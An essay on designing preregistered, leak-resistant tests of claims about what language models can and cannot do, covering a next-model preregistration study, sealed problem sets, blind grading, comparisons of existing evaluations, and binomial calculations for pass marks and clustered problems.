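A dishonest researcher might register the configuration with the most extreme result on the current model, or the one that had produced hacks on the most models so far. The protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks under either strategy. Changing the threshold for what counts as a hack made little difference unless the threshold was very low.

Restricting the list to one company's models weakened the protection more, though the mitigation rate stayed at 50% or above for each company. A researcher could exploit this. The prompt that called AI detection promising produced a hack on all five OpenAI models from GPT 5 Chat to GPT 5.4, then failed on GPT 5.5. A researcher who registered that prompt for OpenAI's next model would have succeeded four times out of five. In the four cases where the next model came from another company, the hack never carried over.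 Readers should therefore be suspicious of a registration that lists only one company without a good reason.

A protocol for rejecting false results is useful only if it also keeps true ones. To test whether this one does, the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower in 55% to 95% of pairs. These effects replicated on the next model about as often as they did on the original model with fresh samples.

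The protocol doesn't prevent someone from registering many studies and reporting one. If each of ten configurations has a 27% chance of carrying over, independently of the others, there is a 96% chance that at least one does. Registries can make this harder to hide. According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, the registry AsPredicted flags entries that are too similar and links similar ones registered within days of each other.

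### When is a model released?

The researchers state that the later models did not exist when they registered the study. They took the release dates from OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models. OpenRouter's *xAI* page dates Grok 4.20 to 31 March, six days after the registration. But the *Release Notes* from SpaceXSI, the company that makes Grok, list the model as live on 10 March, 15 days before the registration.

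Nothing suggests that the researchers tried Grok 4.20 early, and the March versions may have differed. But readers have to trust that they didn't, and the protocol was meant to remove the need for that trust. The conclusion doesn't depend on this model, since Claude Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April and none of the seven hacks carried over to it. A registration should define release as the first public access anywhere, including previews. This definition still doesn't cover a developer's staff and invited testers, who can use a model before the public can.

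### Registering a limitation claim

The researchers did not test this protocol on limitation claims, so their 73% does not apply to that use. In their study, the correct answer stayed the same whichever model read the reviews. If one model reported AI-written reviews and the next did not, the first was wrong. A limitation claim is about the model itself, so it may be true of the old model even if the new one succeeds.

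Suppose that on 5 December 2026 a researcher claims that leading models cannot revise a timetable when its constraints change. In her pilot, the best current model solved 10 of 100 problems. She registers the following rules:

- **Claim:** leading models solve at most 20% of such problems.
- **Model:** the first flagship model that any of four named companies releases to the public after the registration.
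- **Test:** 100 new problems, one attempt each, with a fixed prompt, tools and token budget. An answer in the wrong format gets one retry and then counts as wrong.
- **Result:** 30 or more correct solutions refute the claim, 20 or fewer support it, and anything in between leaves it undecided.
- **Deadline:** if no eligible model appears by 31 March 2027, she reports that the test did not take place.

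A model that truly solves 20% of such problems would reach 30 out of 100 only about 1% of the time. The rule about flagship models prevents a critic from waiting for a weak model. The June study used mid-tier models, which was reasonable for testing research tools but would not support a claim about the best models available.

The researcher should also write down what she will conclude from each possible result. For example, *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of what models say about themselves, fixed a direction and numerical range for every main claim before scoring the test data, along with replacement wording in case the claim failed. Nine of the thirteen predictions held.

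### Progress or manipulation?

Suppose the new model solves 45 of the 100 problems. This refutes the claim about leading models, but it doesn't show that the pilot was wrong, since the new model may be better. The researcher can find out by running the old model on the same 100 problems at the same time. If the old model also solves about 45, the pilot problems were probably unrepresentative. If it solves about 10 again, the new model is better at these problems with this prompt.

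That comparison can't show whether she tuned her prompt to make the old model fail, because the old model would fail with it again. A colleague who doubts the claim should write a second prompt and register it at the same time. Both models then attempt the problems with each prompt. The invented scores below show how to tell the explanations apart.

| Explanation | Old model, her prompt | Old model, colleague's prompt | New model, her prompt | New model, colleague's prompt |
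|---|---|---|---|---|
| The new model is better | 10 | 12 | 45 | 47 |
| Her prompt held the old model back | 10 | 44 | 43 | 46 |
| The limitation persists | 10 | 12 | 11 | 13 |

She could also register how much progress she expects. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, fitted curves that predict a model's score on harder tasks from its scores on standard benchmarks. They registered the curves in May 2024, checked them about four months later on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and found the predictions accurate. If a new model solves 45 timetables and a curve like this predicted about 45, general progress is enough to explain the result. If the curve predicted 15, the developer may have trained the model on this kind of problem, or the problems may have leaked.

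Because models improve, the protocol is a harder test for sceptics than for enthusiasts. A sceptic who predicts that the next model will fail has to allow for whatever its developer has improved, so a correct prediction is fairly strong evidence. The same improvements help a company that predicts success, and its prediction could come true even if it had exaggerated the old model's abilities.

### Keeping the old model available

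The comparison requires the old model to still be running when the new one is released. On its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model and acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparisons. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models in the June study, retired on 30 November 2026. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for most models but may give only two weeks for previews. GPT-5 will shut down on 11 December, so a researcher who chose it as the old model on 5 December would have six days left to use it.

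The wait for a new model is usually longer than that. A researcher who registered on a random date during the June study would have waited a median of 10.3 days, and a mean of 14.5, for an eligible model from any of the four companies. The wait for one company's next flagship can be much longer. SpaceXSI released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 on 8 July, 12 August and 21 September. The researcher should choose an old model that will remain available well past her deadline, or an open-weight model that she can store herself.

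Settings can also become unavailable. Four of the 11 configurations in the June study changed the temperature or top-p, which control how random a model's output is. Anthropic's documentation states that Claude 4.7 and later models reject non-default values for these settings. The study still reports results for those configurations on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which it ran through OpenRouter, so it is unclear whether the settings reached the models. A registration should specify what happens if a setting is no longer available. PREP-Eval also asks evaluators to explain in their final report every departure from the plan.

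### Keeping the problems private

The June study used reviews and diaries from public datasets. A limitation test needs private problems, and the researcher should register them in encrypted form because the model to be tested may still be in training at that point. The pilot should use different problems, since every question she sends to a company's model passes through that company's servers.

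A public description of the task could also help a developer prepare for it. The Open Science Framework lets researchers hide a registration for a limited time, so the timetable researcher could file a dated registration in December without revealing the task until after the run. If a developer still trains its model on timetables and the model then solves 45 new ones, her claim about timetables is wrong, regardless of how the model learned to solve them. Testing a broader claim that models cannot revise plans would require a second kind of problem in the sealed set, such as rerouting deliveries after a road closes.

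## What the cases share, and a test design built from them

Registering a study before the next model comes out stops a researcher from trying the test on that model first. She could still use flawed problems, mark the answers unfairly or give the model too little time. The other designs have mostly different gaps, so combining designs can close most of them.

### Ten tests compared

| Test | Rules fixed | Answers available | Model fixed | Run by; marked by | What could leak | All attempts reported? |
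|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's puzzles, 2025 | No pass mark | Long before | Before the test | Apple; a simulator | Known solutions | Averages, without badly formatted answers |
| USAMO, 2025 | Before marking | Around the time of the test | Before the contest | MathArena's team; four judges | Similar older problems | Yes |
| First Proof, June 2026 | Before the run, with some details settled during marking | After the run | Before the run | First Proof; 30 referees | Closely related papers | Yes, for the ten chosen problems |
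| OpenAI's ten results, August 2026 | Not stated | None known | Unreleased version | OpenAI; Lean | Overlooked papers | No |
| FrontierMath Erdős, 2026 | Before the run | None known | Before the run | Epoch AI; Lean | Related published work | Yes |
| Reinventing SDPO, 2026 | Goal set before the run | January 2026 | Trained without the answer | Epoch AI | The SDPO paper, for newer models | Epoch AI disclosed the models' reruns |
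| Backtested forecasts | Usually after the events | Before the test | Often after the events | Researchers; recorded outcomes | Training data, search results, choice of questions | Varies |
| Metaculus bot tournaments | Before the events | After the forecasts | Before the forecasts | Metaculus; public records | Betting odds, but not outcomes | Yes |
| Registered drug trials | Before the first patient, if on time | After the trial | Same drug throughout | Usually the sponsor | Early results, if registered late | Often not |
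| Next-model study, 2026 | 25 March | Before the test | Afterwards, with one doubtful case | The researchers; a program | Early access to the model | Yes |

Testers have handled leakage better than the other problems. Live tournaments and open conjectures offer the strongest protection, because nobody can leak the outcome of an event that hasn't happened or a proof that doesn't exist. First Proof relied on secrecy, and the olympiad test relied on testing quickly. According to Nature, First Proof's June test was the first to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal marking by mathematicians. Even in these designs, models can get some help from related material, such as a published proof of a similar theorem, and in backtests the answer itself can leak.

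The cases do least to prevent moving the goalposts. Most of the rules in the second column cover how to mark one answer, not how to interpret the total. First Proof's referees had a definition of a passing proof, but nobody had decided how many passing proofs would show that models can do research mathematics, so newspapers could report six out of ten as a defeat for AI. The drug trials do better because researchers register primary outcomes, though they sometimes switch them. The next-model study also fixed its thresholds in advance.

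A fixed list of problems makes selective reporting hard, because readers can see which results are missing. Adamczewski and Bloom built FrontierMath Erdős partly in response to a 2026 lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who named four faults in the evidence about AI and research mathematics. People announce successes but not failures, often leave out the cost, and don't make clear how much mathematicians helped or how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add a fifth, that nobody compares different models on the same problems. Their fixed list, budget and software address every fault except the overlap with the literature, which they try to limit by using open problems. A test of a claimed limitation also needs a pass mark, which none of the five faults concerns.

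No design in the table guarantees that a model performs as well as it can. First Proof and Metaculus partly address this by letting entrants, who want high scores, build their own software. A critic testing a claimed limitation has an incentive to get low scores.

### The protocol

The order of these steps matters, because each one removes a choice that the tester could otherwise make after seeing some results.

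1. **State the claim and the models it covers.** "Models cannot do X" might become "the models on this list solve at most 5% of problems of this kind". If the list includes future models, a stranger should be able to tell whether a new release belongs on it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* recommends naming model families, setting thresholds such as a price per token or a minimum benchmark score, and deciding beforehand how to treat an entirely new family.

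2. **Name the result that would refute the claim.** Name the result that would support it too, and leave a gap between them, since a score close to the claimed limit can't settle much.

3. **Obtain held-out problems and check them.** Each problem needs an unpublished solution that a second expert has verified, and a note from its author on the closest published result. The tester can have a model search for existing answers, under an agreement that its developer keeps no data, and should record every problem dropped and why. The need for a known solution rules out many open problems. Adamczewski and Bloom report that FrontierMath: Open Problems, a separate set, comes with an estimate that 10–40% of its problems are unsolvable in the required form. A failure on one of those would say nothing about the model.

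4. **Fix the elicitation, the attempts and the budget.** This covers the prompt, tools, software, tokens and time. Somebody who doubts the claim should set up the model, or at least write a second prompt. The rules also have to cover unusable answers. In the next-model study, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave too few valid answers on either task, so the researchers left it out. If a limitation test counted such answers as failures, a formatting problem could appear to support the claim. It is safer to declare a run void if, say, more than 5% of the answers are unusable.

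5. **Register the plan and seal the problems.** For *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of how neural networks represent fluids, researchers wrote software that opened the sealed test data only if the registered plan was on file and unmodified. The plan should also state what happens after a departure from it. The registered rule in *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) was that any recorded departure would make every claim "descriptive only". When one occurred, the researchers applied the rule and gave no verdicts.

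6. **Run old and new models together.** They should get the same problems under the same conditions. The old model's score helps to separate progress from a change in difficulty.

7. **Grade blind.** Graders should not know which system wrote an answer or, if possible, whether a person did. They also need enough time. First Proof's referees repeatedly found proofs that covered the routine parts in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest step, as Abouzaid and colleagues report. A grader who skims such a proof could easily pass it.

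8. **Publish everything.** This means every problem, answer, mark, cost and failed run. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), a study of pretraining, includes a public list of its registered predictions, each marked as passed, failed or unscoreable. The researchers never convert an unscoreable prediction into a pass or a failure. By contrast, Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI summarised the model's attempts for only ten of its 372 October results.

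9. **Set an expiry date.** After that date, nobody should cite the result as a fact about current models without repeating the test. Olympiad scores went from 5% to 95% in a year, so six months would be a generous limit for a claim about leading models.

### A worked example with 60 problems

Suppose a critic claims that a particular model solves at most 5% of some class of problems. She collects 60 new problems that fairly represent the class. They are independent, so solving one tells us nothing about whether the model will solve another. The model gets one attempt at each. She registers three possible verdicts:

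- no problems solved supports the claim;
- one to six solved leaves it undecided;
- seven or more solved refutes it.

If the model's true success rate is p, its chance of solving exactly k problems follows the binomial formula:

C(60, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)⁶⁰⁻ᵏ

Here C(60, k) is the number of ways to choose k problems from 60. At a true rate of 5%, the chance of solving none is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The chance of solving exactly one is 60 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵⁹, or 14.5%.

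| Problems solved | Chance at a true rate of 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 14.5% |
| 2 | 22.6% |
| 3 | 23.0% |
| 4 | 17.2% |
| 5 | 10.2% |
| 6 | 4.9% |
| 7 or more | 3.0% |

The last row shows why refutation requires seven solved problems. A model that only just satisfies the claim, with a true rate of 5%, would solve seven or more by luck 3.0% of the time. A lower mark would be unfair to the critic. Four solved problems would be 6.7% of the total, above her limit, but the same model would solve four or more about 35% of the time.

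The test supports the claim only if the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is below the claimed 5%. If the model solves none of the 60 problems, that bound is the success rate p at which it would fail all 60 only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%. (Dividing three by the number of problems gives nearly the same answer.) A single success would push the bound above 5% and leave the claim undecided.

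The next table gives the chance of each verdict for models of different ability.

| True success rate | Supported (0 solved) | Undecided (1–6 solved) | Refuted (7 or more solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 54.7% | 45.3% | Under 0.1% |
| 5% | 4.6% | 92.4% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 60.5% | 39.4% |
| 20% | Under 0.1% | 3.1% | 96.9% |

The test works well when the critic is badly wrong. If a model's true solve rate on such problems is 20%, the test refutes her claim 96.9% of the time. It works less well near her limit. If the true rate is 10%, twice what she allows, the verdict is usually "undecided". The test can also fail to support a true claim, because even a model that solves only 1% of such problems has a 45% chance of solving at least one.

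With 93 problems, she could allow one success and still keep the upper bound just under 5%. If the model's true success rate were 1%, the test would then support her claim 76% of the time instead of 55%.

Ten problems, the number in each First Proof batch, may be enough to show that a model can do something, but they are far too few to show that it almost never can. Zero successes would put the upper bound on its success rate at 26%, so the model could still solve a quarter of all such problems. Requiring three successes to refute a claimed limitation would keep the risk of a false refutation to about 1%, but a model with a true success rate of 20% would reach three only 32% of the time.

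If the claim covers several models, the critic also has to allow for the greater chance that at least one reaches the mark by luck. Five models with a true rate of 5% and independent scores would produce at least one false refutation about 14% of the time. Raising the mark to eight reduces this to about 5%. She could instead choose one model in advance and use only its score to decide.

### Related problems

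All these figures depend on the problems being independent. Suppose the 60 problems come from six templates, with ten versions of each. A model that solves one version will probably solve others, so the 60 results contain less information than 60 independent results would.

Statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Here m is the number of problems in each group, and ρ measures how closely results within a group go together. At ρ = 0 they are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 the model solves either the whole group or none of it. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) includes the case of ten problems per group and ρ = 0.1, where the design effect is 1.9. Sixty problems are then worth about 32 independent ones. Zero successes would put the upper bound at roughly 9%, so it would no longer support the critic's claim. (Using the reduced number in the binomial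 formula is only an approximation.)

At ρ = 1 she effectively has six independent problems, so zero successes gives an upper bound of 39%. The refutation threshold also fails, because solving a single template produces ten successes. If the model has a 5% chance of solving each template, the chance that it solves at least one of the six, which is enough to refute the claim, is 26% instead of 3.0%.

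Repeated attempts don't make up for a shortage of problems. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, quotes a warning by Miller that several answers to the same question are not independent draws. Six attempts at each of ten problems therefore don't count as 60 problems. The tester should average the attempts for each problem, then calculate the uncertainty from the ten averages.

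The usual formula for a margin of error is also unsuitable here. It relies on the central limit theorem, which works for large samples, and it gives a margin of zero when the model solves no problems, however few were tested. In simulations of grouped questions for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups explicitly gave reliable intervals at every sample size.

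Careful collections can contain related problems too. Bloom chose the 68 Erdős conjectures so that settling one would not immediately settle another, with the deliberate exception of three that propose different answers to the same question. But seven of the 68 concern Sidon sets, which are sets of whole numbers whose pairwise sums are all different. Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that a single new insight might settle all seven, though they would find this surprising. In the critic's test, seven successes from one insight would have refuted her claim.

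The choice of what to count can matter as much. In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas and colleagues (2026) reported that their best system had settled 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the 353 were formal statements, some of them parts or variants of the same problem. The nine settled statements belonged to seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously settled. The same work could therefore count as nine, seven or four successes. A tester can avoid this ambiguity by taking only one problem from each template, paper or research question, or by registering groups of related problems and counting the groups.

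### Objections to clean tests

Clean problems are hard to produce, and testing uses them up. Once a company's model has received a question, the tester usually has to trust the company not to train on it, and publishing the full results exposes the questions to everyone. *Readable Is Not Steerable* worked within this limit by opening each of its sealed test sets exactly once.

A tester can make a supply of clean problems last longer by collecting 120, drawing 60 at random for the first test and keeping the rest sealed for a later one. *Natural Ungrokking* describes a similar reserve of models, trained for a future replication without anyone looking at how they performed. Used problems also remain clean for any model that was finished before the test and has not been updated since.

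A problem can also be new but familiar. Three systems solved First Proof's new problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof, and Problem 1 may have been more familiar than its contributors realised. They took several days to find their answer, but a referee pointed out that an expert who knew certain recent papers well could solve it in a few hours.

This matters mainly for claims that models cannot find new ideas, because an adapted proof is weak evidence against those. Even experts may need time to recognise a new idea because, as Adamczewski and Bloom point out, a famously difficult problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everybody had missed. The tester can ask the problem's author beforehand what would count as a new idea in a solution.

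Difficulty can change from one round to the next, which makes scores from different rounds hard to compare. First Proof reported that its October reviewers judged the open-weight system to be generally less capable than GPT 5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. Running GPT 5.2 Pro on the October problems would have tested that judgment. Drawing both rounds at random from one collection of 120 problems would also help, because any difference in difficulty would then be due to chance. The tester could calculate how large that difference was likely to be.

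Waiting is also a drawback. In the next-model study, the longest gap between releases came over the winter holidays, and forecasting questions can take months or years to resolve. Li and colleagues point out that the most capable models tend to have the most recent training cutoffs, which leaves the fewest past events for testing them. A comparison of several models can use only events later than all their cutoffs. By the time enough events have accumulated, developers may have released newer models.

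Marking also takes time. At First Proof's June standard of at least two reports per solution, testing two models on 60 research problems would require at least 240 reports. Few groups could afford that, so most researchers should start with a cheap pilot on problems that may have leaked. If models fail even those, a clean test may be worth the money. If they succeed, the researcher should check for leakage before claiming anything.

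Because of these costs, testers tend to favour tasks that a computer can mark, which leaves out much of mathematics. The problems in two existing sets of open problems require an object that a program can check, such as a graph or an algorithm, but most open problems require a proof of a general statement. The checking programs can also be wrong. Adamczewski and Bloom report that one of the two sets lost two problems in July 2026 because the programs might not have recognised a correct solution. Lean can check general proofs, but a model may find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. Neither approach measures the ability to ask good questions. Abouzaid and colleagues say they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI systems can produce interesting new conjectures.

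In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended tasks. They argue that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use easily verified tasks, where progress has been rapid. If they are right, a collection of clean tests could accurately measure performance on those tasks but give a misleading picture of research as a whole.

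Their evidence for a gap includes the two papers by AI agents that expert reviewers rejected in a study Kapoor coauthored. Two rejections from one study can't show that the gap is *growing*. That would take the same kind of open-ended test at several dates, with old and new models tested together. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests regularly with improved models. Most of the protocol would still apply, including registration, blind grading and full publication, but the sample would be much smaller. With ten research papers instead of 60 problems, even ten rejections would leave an upper bound of 26% on the acceptance rate.

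Even a clean score can't test a claim about all future models. The critic's 4.9% bound applies only to the model that attempted her problems. She could generalise from 60 problems to the rest of the class because she had a fair sample of that class. Nobody can take a fair sample of models that don't exist yet, and later models will differ from current ones in ways their developers choose. Repeating the test on each new model would show how quickly the score is changing. If she predicts that models will still be below 5% in 2030, she should give that forecast a probability.
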